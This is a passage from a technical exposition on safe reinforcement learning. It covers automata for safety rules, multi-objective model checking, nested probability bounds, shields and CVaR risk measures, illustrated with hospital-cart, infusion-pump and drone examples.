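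A safety property is *regular* if some finite automaton recognises its bad prefixes. Every safety property that LTL can express is regular, and Goodall and colleagues give a simple grammar for writing such properties. It allows simple facts and their negations, "and", "or", "next" and "always". It excludes "eventually" and "until", as well as the negation of longer formulas, because ¬G ¬a is equivalent to "eventually a". The alarm rule fits the grammar because F≤2 acknowledged can be written with "next" as "acknowledged now, or at the next step, or at the one after". The grammar also omits weak until, which could be added safely because its violations always show after finitely many steps. Automata can also check some rules that no LTL formula expresses, such as "report your position on every even-numbered step".

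### The product construction

The product construction combines the automaton with the model of the pump, so that a rule about history becomes a rule about states. It has four steps:

1. Pair every state s of the model with every memory state q. The pair (s, q) means that the pump is in s and the automaton is in q.
2. Let the automaton read the label of the starting state before the agent acts. An alarm that is already sounding would otherwise go uncounted.
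3. Keep the actions and their probabilities. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the table's entry for q and the label of s′.
4. Mark every pair whose memory state is "violated" as unsafe.

Suppose an alarm is sounding at the start of a treatment, and no other alarm will follow. The agent can check the line, which acknowledges the alarm with probability 0.9, or it can keep infusing. The starting pair is (sounding, two steps left). A check leads to (acknowledged, idle) with probability 0.9 and to (sounding, one step left) with probability 0.1. A second check also fails with probability 0.1, so an agent that checks immediately has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. An agent that infuses for one step first has time for only one check, so its risk is 10%.

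Goodall and colleagues state the general result. For every policy,

Pr(the run satisfies φ) = 1 − Pr(the run's counterpart ever reaches "violated").

Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the original model has exactly one counterpart in the product, with the same probability. The counterpart reaches "violated" exactly when the run has a bad prefix, which for a safety property means that the run violates it. The probability of violating the property therefore equals the probability of reaching "violated", and the equation for the least achievable risk applies to pairs just as it did to states.

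A policy for the product chooses its action based on the pair (s, q), so in the original model it is a policy with a small memory. Goodall and colleagues add that there is always a policy of this kind that achieves the least risk. Methods designed for plain avoidance therefore still work, as long as the agent has access to the memory state. Belzner and Wirsing, for example, assign a positive cost to every state that violates φ and require the total cost to be zero with probability at least p. For the alarm rule, φ is "not violated".

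Rewriting a requirement as avoidance makes the model larger. A model of 10,000 states grows to as many as 40,000 with the two-step deadline and as many as 320,000 with a 30-step deadline. Some of the pairs may be unreachable, and a designer who cares only about this one rule can merge all the violated pairs into a single state, which reduces the 320,000 to 310,001. Even so, a single 30-step deadline can push a modest model past the size at which Goodall and colleagues estimate that linear programming becomes intractable.

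### Ordering rules, budgets and deadlines

Another of the hospital's rules might be that the pump must not start before the valve has sent a signal confirming that it is open:

¬start W confirmed.

This rule needs three memory states: waiting, confirmed and violated. Suppose the signal lasts for only one step, and in 10% of treatments it fails to arrive before the pump is ready. An agent that knows only that the pump is ready has to act the same way whether or not the signal has arrived. If it always starts the pump, it breaks the rule in 10% of treatments, and if it never does, no patient gets the drug. With the memory states, it can start the pump exactly when the rule permits.

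For a limit on the total dose, the memory is the amount the pump may still give. If the limit is 100 units and the pump delivers whole units, there are 101 remainders (0 to 100) and one violated state. If the pump can deliver any fraction of a unit, the number of remainders may be unlimited. The designer can then count every dose as rounded up to the next whole unit, which is safe but slightly stricter than the original rule.

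Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a similar memory works for discounted costs. After each step, they subtract the cost just incurred from the remaining budget and divide the result by γ to express it in terms of the next step's costs. The total discounted cost stays within the budget exactly when the remaining budget never falls below zero. This requires that costs are never negative, because a later negative cost could bring a run that had exceeded its budget back within it.

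Some budgets apply to a moving window, such as at most four doses in any 24 hours. If each step lasts an hour and the pump gives at most one dose per step, the automaton has to store which of the last 23 hours included a dose. There are 10,903 ways to place up to four doses in 23 hours, which is a lot of memory for such a short rule but workable for a small model.

Any "eventually" requirement with a deadline can be rewritten as avoidance by adding a countdown. For the cart, which must deliver within 30 steps, the memory records how many steps remain and whether the delivery has happened. Without a deadline, there would be no bad prefix for an automaton to recognise.

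To require that a run obey several rules at once, the designer tracks the rules' automata in parallel. The alarm rule has three memory states besides "violated", the valve rule has two and the dose limit has 101. That gives 3 × 2 × 101 = 606 combinations, plus a single violated state if breaking any one of the rules counts as failure. A model of 10,000 states would grow to about 6 million states.

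### Several limits at once

A combined rule has one limit for every kind of failure. The hospital may prefer separate limits, because an overdose is worse than a late acknowledgement. (Separate limits promise less about the rules together: if two rules each hold with probability 95%, the chance that a run obeys both could be as low as 90%.)

Suppose the hospital wants the cart to avoid collisions with probability at least 95% and to deliver within 20 steps with probability at least 25%. The main corridor fails the first requirement because its collision risk is 9.6%, and the service wing fails the second because it takes 30 steps. But an agent can satisfy both by mixing the two routes. If it takes the main corridor on a fraction q of trips, it delivers in time with probability 0.904 × q, so q must be at least 0.276. The collision limit requires q to be at most 0.309. If the hospital asked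 for 30% of deliveries within 20 steps, no policy could comply.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) solves this problem in general. The method first uses automata to turn the requirements into probabilities of reaching certain target states. Each automaton must separately record whether its rule has failed, since a run that has broken one rule can still break another.

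The method then sets up a linear program. Its main variables are y(s, a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. For each state that is not a target, these numbers must balance:

(expected departures from s) − (expected arrivals at s) = (probability of starting in s).

Once a run reaches a target it stays there, so the expected number of first arrivals at a target equals the probability of reaching it. That probability is a linear function of the variables, so each limit on a probability adds one linear inequality. For the cart, if each route counts as a single action, the variables are the probabilities of choosing each route, and the inequalities are the two conditions on q.

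Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The designer turns a solution into a policy by choosing action a in state s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, b) over all actions b available in s. This policy is usually randomized, and in the original model it may also need the automata's memory. Etessami and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the limits, solving the linear program gives one of this form that does.

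The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but it can grow much faster with the number and length of the rules. Ten rules with four memory states each multiply the model's size by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million. If the designer writes the rules in LTL, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with their length. Etessami and colleagues note that the worst case is just as bad for a single LTL formula, but that in typical applications the model is far larger than the formulas.

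A hospital that hasn't yet chosen its limits may want to see the whole trade-off. For the cart, it is a straight line with one route at each end. Trips through the main corridor avoid a collision and arrive in time with probability 90.4%. Trips through the service wing avoid a collision with probability 97.0% but never arrive in time. In other models, the number of corners on the trade-off curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states, even for two requirements. Etessami and colleagues therefore compute an approximate curve that comes within a factor of 1 + ε of every achievable combination, in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

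### Which constraints convert into which?

Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraints used in research on safe reinforcement learning, all for runs of a fixed length. They say that one type of constraint transforms into another if every constraint of the first type has a counterpart of the second type that allows exactly the same policies. They conclude that limits on average cost all transform into a limit on the average cost at each step, and that limits that must hold with probability 1 transform into a limit on the cost at each step. For the avoidance constraint, which they call a joint chance constraint, they offer only a stricter substitute, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps.

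| Constraint | Conversion in the survey | Does adding memory turn it into avoidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost at most d | average cost at each step | no, it limits an average |
| Average number of unsafe steps at most d | average cost at each step | no, it limits an average |
| Probability of ever being unsafe at most δ | stricter substitute only | it already is avoidance |
| Average cost at step t at most dₜ | the general form for averages | no, it limits an average |
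| Total cost at most d, with probability 1 | cost at each step, with probability 1 | yes, with the remaining budget |
| Cost at every step at most d, with probability 1 | cost at each step, with probability 1 | yes, without extra memory |
| Cost at step t at most dₜ, with probability 1 | the general form for probability 1 | yes, with a clock |

Two of these conversions fail if the survey's definition is read literally. To convert a limit on total cost, Wachi and colleagues set the limit at each step to the remaining budget (or to its average). But the remaining budget depends on the costs the policy has already incurred, while the definition requires limits that are fixed in advance.

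Suppose a pump can give one unit in the morning, one in the evening, or both, and the total must not exceed one unit. The evening state is the same whether or not the pump gave a morning dose. Any fixed limits on the two steps that allow each dose on its own must also allow a policy that gives both, which exceeds the total limit.

Adding memory to the state fixes both conversions. When the limit must hold with probability 1, the state can record the remaining budget, and exceeding it becomes a violation at the step where it happens. When the limit applies to the average, the state can record the total so far, and the designer can assign that total as a cost at the last step. Memory also allows an exact conversion of avoidance into expected cost, as with the hospital's isolation area. The survey's substitute is stricter because it adds no memory and assigns a cost to every unsafe step.

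### What the construction requires

The memory used to track a requirement has to be finite. The rule that a cart must never hand out more parcels than it has collected is a safety property, because every violation has a bad prefix. But if the cart can collect any number of parcels, no finite automaton can keep count. In practice, a physical limit often solves the problem. If the cart holds at most 12 parcels, the automaton needs only one state for each count from 0 to 12 and one for a violation.

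Each run must also satisfy or violate the requirement by itself. An automaton reads one run at a time, so it cannot check that deliveries take less than 25 steps on average, or that patients on two wards have the same average wait. It also cannot determine from a single run how likely the agent was to collide.

Finally, the designer must be able to fix the labels before choosing the policy. "Collision" and "alarm" meet this condition because they describe what is happening to the machine. But suppose the hospital calls the cart "stranded" wherever its chance of reaching a charger is below 90%. That chance depends on what the cart will do next, so changing the policy can change which states count as stranded, and the automaton has no fixed labels to read. The designer can fix the labels by calling a state stranded only if no policy would give the cart a 90% chance from there. The designer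 can calculate those states from the model in advance, but this rule is more lenient, because it allows the cart to enter a state from which it could reach a charger but, under its actual policy, probably won't.

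## Does a bound on total risk limit the risk run along the way?

A bound on total risk limits the risk along the way only on average. An agent whose initial risk is 5% can still end up in a situation where it crashes half the time, as long as it gets there rarely enough. The rule about the "stranded" cart, whose labels changed with the policy, was meant to forbid situations like this. To state such a rule exactly, a designer needs a nested formula, which has one probability bound inside another.

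### Two plans with the same risk

Suppose a delivery drone can follow one of two plans. Plan A takes it past a power line, where it crashes with probability 0.05 in a single step. Plan B takes it through a valley, where it meets a squall with probability 0.1. We call this state K, and from K the drone crashes with probability 0.5. Under either plan, if the drone gets through without crashing, it is safe for good. Plan B's risk is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the same as plan A's, so both plans satisfy P≥0.95(G ¬crash).

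After one step, 5% of the runs under plan A have crashed and the rest have no risk left. Under plan B, no run has crashed yet, but 10% of the runs are in K, where the risk of crashing is 50%. If we count a crashed run as having a risk of 100%, the average risk over all runs is 5% under both plans. In general, while an agent follows its policy, its risk may rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average stays at its initial value.

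The average does limit how often the risk can get high. If the drone reaches states with a risk of at least r in a fraction x of its runs, it crashes in at least a fraction x·r of all runs, so x can be at most 0.05/r. The drone can therefore face a risk of 50% or more in at most 10% of runs, which is the share under plan B, and a risk of 10% or more in at most half.

### A bound inside a bound

To limit how often the drone gets into serious danger, the designer can write

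P≥0.95(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)).

The inner formula, P≥0.9(G ¬crash), is true in a state if the drone has at least a 90% chance of never crashing from there. We call a state *hot* if the risk of crashing from it is above 10%, which makes the inner formula false. The whole formula requires that at least 95% of runs never enter a hot state.

Under plan A, the only hot state is the crash, so 95% of runs stay out of hot states and the plan passes. Under plan B, K is also hot, and the drone enters it in 10% of runs, so only 90% of runs stay out of hot states and the plan fails.

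Half of the runs that enter K end without a crash, but under the nested formula these near misses are failures, just as crashes are. Plan B's 10% failure rate is therefore 5% crashes and 5% near misses. Because every crash is a failure under the nested formula, any policy that satisfies it also satisfies P≥0.95(G ¬crash). The reverse is not true, since plan B satisfies P≥0.95(G ¬crash) but not the nested formula.

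The hospital cart that tosses a weighted coin at the pharmacy door has the same problem as plan B. It takes the main corridor on 31% of trips, which keeps its total risk at 5%, but after one step into that corridor its remaining risk is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%. Under P≥0.95(G P≥0.95(G ¬collision)), every trip through the main corridor counts as a failure, and the cart may use that corridor on only about 2% of trips.

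A stricter flat formula can also limit the risk run along the way. If the drone's total risk is at most 0.5%, it can enter hot states in at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of runs, so P≥0.995(G ¬crash) guarantees the nested formula. However, this flat formula is ten times as strict about crashes, and it rejects plan A, which the nested formula accepts.

### The trap at an outer bound of 1

A designer might want the drone's risk *never* to exceed 10%, and so raise the outer bound to 1:

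P≥1(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)).

This formula forbids any chance of a crash. A drone that has just crashed has no chance of avoiding a crash, so the inner formula is false at that moment and the run counts as a failure. The outer bound of 1 requires such runs to have probability zero. The formula is therefore equivalent to P≥1(G ¬crash), and replacing the 0.9 with 0.1 or 0.999 would not change which policies pass.

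Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) prove a general version of this in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*. They study a fragment of PCTL that they call continuing PCTL, in which every condition on runs has the form Φ₁ W (Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂). This means that Φ₁ must hold either forever or up to and including the moment when Φ₂ comes true. Their Lemma 1 shows that if the outer bound is 1, one can replace the first Φ₁ with the plain facts about the current state that it implies. For P≥0.9(G ¬crash), the only such fact is ¬crash.

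The remedy is to exempt the crash itself. With ∨ for "or", the formula

P≥1(G(crash ∨ P≥0.9(G ¬crash)))

limits the remaining risk to 10% in every state the drone can reach before a crash. Plan A satisfies it and plan B does not. A designer can also cap the risk of each single step:

P≥1(G(crash ∨ P≥0.99(X ¬crash))).

Under this rule, the drone may never take a step that has more than a 1% chance of ending in a crash. Both plans break the rule, plan A because of the power line and plan B because of what happens in K.

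The table compares the five formulas, with "crash" standing for "collision" in the case of the cart:

| Formula | Plan A | Plan B | Cart, main corridor | Cart, service wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P≥0.95(G ¬crash) | passes | passes | fails (0.904) | passes |
| P≥0.95(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)) | passes | fails (0.90) | fails (0.904) | passes |
| P≥1(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| P≥1(G(crash ∨ P≥0.9(G ¬crash))) | passes | fails | passes | passes |
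| P≥1(G(crash ∨ P≥0.99(X ¬crash))) | fails | fails | passes | passes |

The main corridor has a 1% risk at each step, so it satisfies the cap on single steps even though its total risk is 9.6%. A corridor ten times as long would also satisfy the cap, with a total risk of 63%. A designer can infer little about the total risk from a cap on each step without also knowing how many steps there will be.

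The cap on single steps is easy to enforce. The chance of crashing at the next step depends only on the state and the current action, so the designer can compute it from the model without knowing the rest of the policy. If a state has no action that meets the cap, the drone also has to avoid that state. The remaining risk in K is harder to handle because it depends on what the drone will do later.

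### The agent's own risk and the least achievable risk

Now suppose the drone can also stop in K, which means landing at once and waiting without risk for the squall to pass. Under plan B it still flies on, so its risk in K is still 50%, but the least achievable risk there is now zero.

The inner formula can refer to either of the two numbers, depending on convention. Ohlmann and colleagues evaluate every bound in the formula under the same policy, which they describe as standard when the task is to find a policy. Under this convention K is hot and plan B still fails, because the drone never takes the safe action available at K. They note that in model checking, researchers often allow each probability bound its own policy. The inner formula then requires only that *some* policy would avoid a crash from K with probability at least 0.9. Stopping would, so K is no longer hot, and plan B passes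 with a score of 0.95.

The lenient version amounts to an ordinary avoidance constraint, like the lenient rule about stranded carts. The designer labels a state *trapped* if its lowest achievable risk is above 0.1 and requires P≥0.95(G ¬trapped). K is trapped unless the stop action is available. This version is reasonable if something ensures that the drone will use its escape, such as a backup controller that takes over in a squall.

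Labels fixed in advance do not work for the drone's own risk, because that risk depends on the policy, and the constraint is meant to help choose the policy. Suppose that in K the drone flies on with probability q and lands otherwise. Its risk in K is then q/2, so K is hot if q is above 0.2. If the designer labels K as hot in advance, she forbids the drone from going there even if it would always land. If she does not, she allows it to fly on every time.

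### The policy with the least risk can fail

The policy with the lowest total risk can fail the nested formula even when a riskier policy passes. Suppose the squall catches the drone in only 8% of runs. Plan B's total risk then falls to 4%, below plan A's 5%, but its nested score is 0.92, so it still fails while plan A passes.

Ohlmann and colleagues make the same point in their Example 1, where both bounds are 7/12, or about 0.58. The policy least likely to reach a bad label avoids it with probability 3/4 but scores only 1/2 on the nested formula, so it fails. Another policy avoids the label with probability 2/3 and also scores 2/3 on the nested formula, so it meets both bounds.

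The states listed in the example are inconsistent. Both s₅ and s₇ carry the bad label, yet the text counts s₅ under one policy and s₇ under the other among the states from which the agent probably avoids that label. The example's probabilities and its claim still hold in a slightly different model. In that model, the first policy enters a state like K half the time, with a 50% risk of reaching the label from there, and is otherwise safe. It avoids the label with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 but stays out of hot states only half the time. The second policy reaches the label directly with probability 1/3 and is otherwise safe, so it avoids both the label and hot states with probability 2/3.

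The drone example also suggests an objection to nested constraints. A designer who enforces one may be accepting more crashes to have fewer near misses, and someone who cares only about the number of crashes has no reason to do that. A defender can reply that a near miss is often bad in itself. If the drone carried a passenger, a flight that survived a squall at even odds would hardly count as safe. The 50% is also only an estimate, and if the true risk in K is 80%, plan B is much worse than it looked. This reply is convincing when people are exposed to the danger, but less so for a drone over an empty valley.

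The result also depends on how much detail the model contains. Suppose the modeller leaves out the weather and merges K with the state of a drone that has missed the squall. The merged state has a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, so it is not hot and plan B passes, even though the flights are the same. Adding a weather sensor to the drone, and its readings to the model, could make the plan fail again, even though a warning gives the drone a chance to land. Leaving out the weather does not affect a bound on total risk, because the model predicts the same number of crashes with or without it. Anyone who writes a nested formula therefore has to decide whose information the inner probability should reflect.

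### Can a flat formula do the same job?

Ohlmann and colleagues claim in their Theorem 1 that some formulas of continuing PCTL are not equivalent to any flat formula. A formula is flat if no probability bound is inside another, though it may combine several bounds with "and", "or" and "not". The claim is correct, but the paper's proof does not establish it.

The proof uses the formula

P≥1(c W P≥1/2(c W (c ∧ a))),

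where a and c are any two labels. It considers flat formulas built from "until" and "weak until" but leaves out "next", although PCTL includes it. A more serious problem is that the nested formula is itself equivalent to a flat one, P≥1/2(c W (c ∧ a)). If the flat formula is true at the start, the outer weak until is satisfied immediately. The proof overlooks this case. Conversely, suppose the nested formula is true. Then each run (apart from a set with probability zero) either keeps c forever or keeps it until a state from which at least half of the runs satisfy c W (c ∧ a). Either way, at least half of all runs satisfy it from the start. A lemma in the paper's own appendix implies the same equivalence.

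The drone example gives a valid proof if plan A begins with one uneventful step before the power line and "crash" is the only label in the model, so that K has no label. Under both plans, no label then appears at steps 0 and 1. The drone crashes at step 2 with probability 0.05, and otherwise it never crashes.

The two plans now produce the same sequences of labels with the same probabilities. A flat formula depends only on these, whichever temporal operators it contains, so it is true of both plans or of neither. But the formula P≥0.95(G P≥0.9(G ¬crash)) is true of plan A and false of plan B. It belongs to continuing PCTL, because G φ is the same as φ W (φ ∧ false), so it is a formula of the kind the theorem describes.

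The same argument rules out the automata that turned deadlines and dose limits into avoidance problems, because an automaton reads only labels and the labels here are identical. A limit on expected cost also fails if the costs depend only on labels.

However, the theorem concerns formulas that must give the right answer in *every* model. In a single model, a flat formula may be equivalent to the nested one. When the drone can stop in K and flies on with probability q, the nested formula allows exactly the policies with q ≤ 0.2. These are the policies with a total risk of at most 1%, so in this model P≥0.99(G ¬crash) allows the same policies. If the squall catches the drone in 20% of runs instead of 10%, the equivalent formula becomes P≥0.98(G ¬crash). A designer would have to solve the model to find the right threshold, and solve it again whenever the model changed.

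### Safe at every decision, unsafe overall

If a bound on the total does not limit the risk along the way, a designer might instead check every decision separately. Many shields work like this. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis that tests shields in driving simulators, describes a design from 2020 that blocks an action if it is too risky compared with the best alternative. Write best(s) for the highest achievable probability of avoiding the unsafe states from s, and best(s, a) for the same probability if the agent first takes action a. The shield allows a if

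best(s, a) ≥ λ · best(s),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and if λ = 0, everything does. If the safest policy avoids the unsafe states with probability 90% and λ is one half, the shield allows any action after which a 45% chance of avoiding them is still achievable. (The thesis says that 20% would be enough, which does not match its own inequality.)

Suppose λ is 0.9 and an agent has to make ten decisions, each between a slow action with no risk and a fast action with a 10% risk of a crash. After a fast action that goes well, the agent could choose only slow actions, so best(s, a) is 0.9 and the shield allows the fast action. The calculation is the same at every decision, so the shield allows the agent to choose the fast action all ten times. An agent that does so survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which makes its total risk of a crash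 about 65%.

The shield mistakenly uses the least achievable risk instead of the agent's actual risk. At each decision, it assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards, but at the next decision the agent is not. Cano Córdoba proves that the shield enforces its specification without blocking more than necessary, but that specification applies to each decision separately. A variant mentioned in the thesis, which requires best(s, a) to be at least λ in absolute terms, would let the same ten actions through.

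Checking each decision separately does give some guarantee about total risk. If the shield looks ahead to the end of the task, then after n decisions the agent has avoided the unsafe states with probability at least λⁿ · best(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. To limit total risk to 10% over ten decisions, λ would have to be about 0.9895, which allows a risk of roughly 1% per decision. The designer can set λ this way only if they know how many decisions there will be. The agent also can't take a single 5% risk and be careful for the rest of the task, even though its total risk would stay well below 10%.

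### When the label changes during learning

Policy-dependent risk also causes problems for learning algorithms. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) want an agent to keep its risk below a limit θ in every state, not just at the start. The agent should choose the best-performing action that meets the limit, or the least risky action if none does. They also want a deterministic policy, because its decisions are easier to explain.

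The example has a cliff on the left, a goal on the right and two positions in between. At the position next to the cliff, the agent can try to go left or right. It moves as intended with probability 0.7 and the opposite way with probability 0.3. At the other position it can only try to go right, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and slips back with probability 0.7. The agent loses a point at every step, so it has a reason to go left, which ends the episode sooner, usually over the cliff. The limit θ is 0.85, which is far too high for a real system but makes the arithmetic easy.

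Suppose the agent's current policy is to go right. To evaluate going left, a simple algorithm calculates the risk of going left once and then returning to the current policy. This risk is 82%, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to going left. Now the agent goes left every time it comes back to the cliff, and its true risk is 89%, which is too high. The algorithm switches back to going right, where the risk of going left once is 82% again, so it alternates between the two policies forever.

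Lee and colleagues break this cycle by never readmitting an action that has once failed. Their algorithm starts with the risk of a crash within one step, which doesn't depend on any later choice, and extends the horizon one step at a time. An action is available at a given horizon only if its estimated risk stayed within the limit at every shorter one. In the example, going left has a risk of 70% within one step, 84.7% within three and 87.8% within five, so the algorithm discards it when the horizon reaches five steps. The set of available actions can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing.

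In a larger cliff world, the simple method labelled unsafe policies as safe for a wide range of limits around 0.8, while the new method ended with policies that respected the limit. The new method is conservative and may discard an action that a later policy would have made acceptable. Lee and colleagues describe further experiments and theory as ongoing work.

Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a deterministic policy, which makes the same choice every time. An agent that goes left on about 82% of its visits to the cliff and right on the others has a risk of exactly 85% there. This satisfies the limit and ends the episode sooner than always going right. The requirement rules out this compromise, just as it rules out the weighted coin in the cart example.

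### What the agent could do

The least achievable risk describes what an agent *could* do, whether or not it does it. Many sensible safety rules also describe what an agent could do. For example, a hospital may require that the cart can always return to its charger, even on trips when it doesn't need to. Logicians call statements about what is possible or necessary *modal*.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a task to be expressible by a scalar Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the current transition. They find that most tasks with several objectives and most tasks that involve an attitude to risk can't be expressed this way. They find the same for most modal tasks, a new class of reinforcement learning problem that they introduce in the paper.

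Suppose someone locks a door between a ward and the charger. A cart in that ward is now stranded, although its position, its actions and the reward for each are unchanged. Under a reward written before the door was locked, the ward would still count as an acceptable place to be. To correct the reward, the designer has to work out again which positions let the cart return to the charger and change the penalties to match.

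When the model changes, an avoidance constraint needs new labels, but a program can compute them. The rule "stay where some policy reaches the charger with probability at least 0.9" stays the same, and value iteration on the updated model finds the states to avoid. A modal rule can therefore still be enforced as avoidance when the model is known, despite the result about rewards.

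## What if it matters how bad the harm is, how long it lasts and who bears it?

An avoidance constraint divides runs into those that enter an unsafe state and those that never do. Suppose the hospital cart does damage in 1% of its runs under each of two policies, but the damage is worth 100 under the first and 1,000 under the second. Both policies satisfy P≥0.99(G ¬damage) and fail at any higher threshold, so no threshold accepts the first and rejects the second.

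Their expected costs differ, at 1 and 10. But a policy under which the cart scrapes a wall in every run, doing 10 worth of damage, also has an expected cost of 10. A hospital that can tolerate scratched paint but not a wrecked scanner needs a measure that depends only on the worst runs.

### The mean of the worst runs

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is such a measure. At a level of 5%, it is the mean cost of the worst 5% of runs. Under the first policy, the worst 5% are the 1% of runs with damage and another 4% without, so the mean is (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 20.

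The exact definition, which Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, recommend to roboticists, starts from a simpler quantity. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the cost Z exceeds with probability at most α. CVaR averages this over all levels from 0 to α:

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : Pr(Z > z) ≤ α}

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du

| Policy | Risk of damage | Expected cost | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% |
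|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 100 in 1% of runs | 1% | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Damage of 1,000 in 1% of runs | 1% | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Damage of 10 in every run | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At a level of 100%, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as the level shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. Requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 is the same as requiring Pr(Z > 0) ≤ α, which is an avoidance constraint. If every failure costs exactly 1, CVaR is the probability of failure divided by α (up to a maximum of 1), so limiting CVaR also sets an avoidance bound. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider bounds on probability suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where costs vary.

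### A deposit for every robot

To decide which measures are sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots. The owner must deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and the size of the deposit is the measure of risk. They argue that it should obey six axioms, which they adapt from finance:

| Axiom | What it requires of the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A robot that costs at least as much as another whatever happens needs at least as large a deposit |
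| Translation invariance | A certain extra cost of c adds exactly c |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | Two robots together need no more than the two separately |
| Comonotone additivity | If the robots' costs rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals the sum |
| Law invariance | Only the probabilities of the various costs matter, whichever events cause them |

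CVaR meets all six, as do the expected cost and the worst case. The mean plus the variance, a popular alternative, meets only translation invariance and law invariance. (Majumdar and Pavone credit it with law invariance alone, but adding a fixed cost c to every outcome raises the mean by c and leaves the variance unchanged.) Suppose one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely outcomes, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same outcomes. The first is never worse, but its costs are more spread out, so its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second. A robot that minimizes this sum therefore picks the second.

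VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose each of two carts independently has a 4% risk of doing damage worth 100. At a level of 5%, the VaR of each is zero. But the chance that at least one does damage is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The agency would require nothing from two owners with one cart each, but 100 from a single owner with both. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision also replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

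The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. CVaR at 5% is only one of these, so the designer still has to choose the weights. The deposit story also assumes that every harm can be priced in money, which is easier to accept for a dented wall than for an injured patient. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity means much for low-level control, where a humanoid robot can't treat keeping its torso upright and keeping its gaze on target as separate tasks.

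When an agent makes decisions over time, a limit on CVaR can be broken before a random event even though it is met after every outcome. Suppose a coin toss sends the cart down one of two corridors. In the first it does damage worth 20 with probability 1/4, and in the second it always causes tyre wear worth 10. The hospital limits CVaR at a level of 50%, which is the average harm over the worst half of runs, to 10. Within either corridor this average is 10, so the limit is met. Before the toss, however, the worst half of all runs includes every run with damage of 20, and the rest are runs with tyre wear, so the average is 12.5 and the limit is broken. This cannot happen with a limit on the probability of failure, because the probability before the toss is the average of the probabilities after it.

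Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end. In the example, this gives 10 in each corridor and therefore 10 before the toss. They concede that the result is harder to interpret, because it is no longer the mean cost of any particular group of runs.

### One bound for each level of harm

A designer who prefers to keep avoidance constraints can set one for each level of severity. For example, the hospital might allow damage of any kind in at most 1% of runs, and damage of 1,000 or more in at most 0.1%. These limits accept the cart that does damage worth 100 and reject the one that does damage worth 1,000. If damage builds up during a run, a counter can track the total, and the linear program for several avoidance limits then works as before.

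Such a ladder leaves open where between two rungs the damage falls. Suppose the damage can never exceed 10,000. The two limits above still allow damage of almost 1,000 in 0.9% of runs and of 10,000 in another 0.1%, which gives an expected cost of 9 + 10 = 19. More rungs narrow the gap:

| Limits | Highest expected cost allowed | Highest CVaR at 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any damage 1%; 1,000 or more 0.1% | 19 | 380 |
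| The same, and 500 or more 0.2% | 15 | 300 |
| The same, and 5,000 or more 0.01% | 10.5 | 210 |

If damage had no maximum, none of these ladders would bound the mean, because the top rung limits how often damage exceeds 5,000 but not by how much.

No ladder is equivalent to a limit on CVaR, however many rungs it has. Suppose the hospital limits CVaR at 5% to 200. A policy that does damage of 1,000 in 1% of runs and none in the rest meets this limit, and so does one that does damage of 10,000 in 0.1% of runs and none in the rest. A ladder that accepts both policies must allow damage of 1,000 or more in 1% of runs and damage of 10,000 in 0.1%. It therefore also accepts a policy that does damage of 1,000 in 0.9% of runs and 10,000 in 0.1%, whose CVaR is 380, which is over the limit.

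The limit on CVaR reduces to a limit on expected cost if the state records the total damage so far. CVaR_α(Z) is the minimum, over all thresholds t, of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α. So it is at most d exactly when, for some t, the expected excess of Z over t is at most α(d − t).

The ladder's rigidity can be an advantage. Under a limit on CVaR, an agent may offset one more catastrophe in a million runs by causing fewer dents. Someone who thinks that preventing dents, however many, can't make up for a death will want a separate limit on deaths, which an avoidance constraint provides.

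### How long the harm lasts

In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the patient's skin measures glucose and a controller adjusts an insulin pump. Too much insulin causes low glucose, or hypoglycaemia. The American Diabetes Association defines level 1 hypoglycaemia as 54 to just under 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and level 2 as below 54, according to *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, a survey of the limits at which hospitals alert a doctor. Of 73 hospitals that list such a limit for adults, 51 call a doctor only at some value below 54, so even a rule about a single reading has no agreed threshold.

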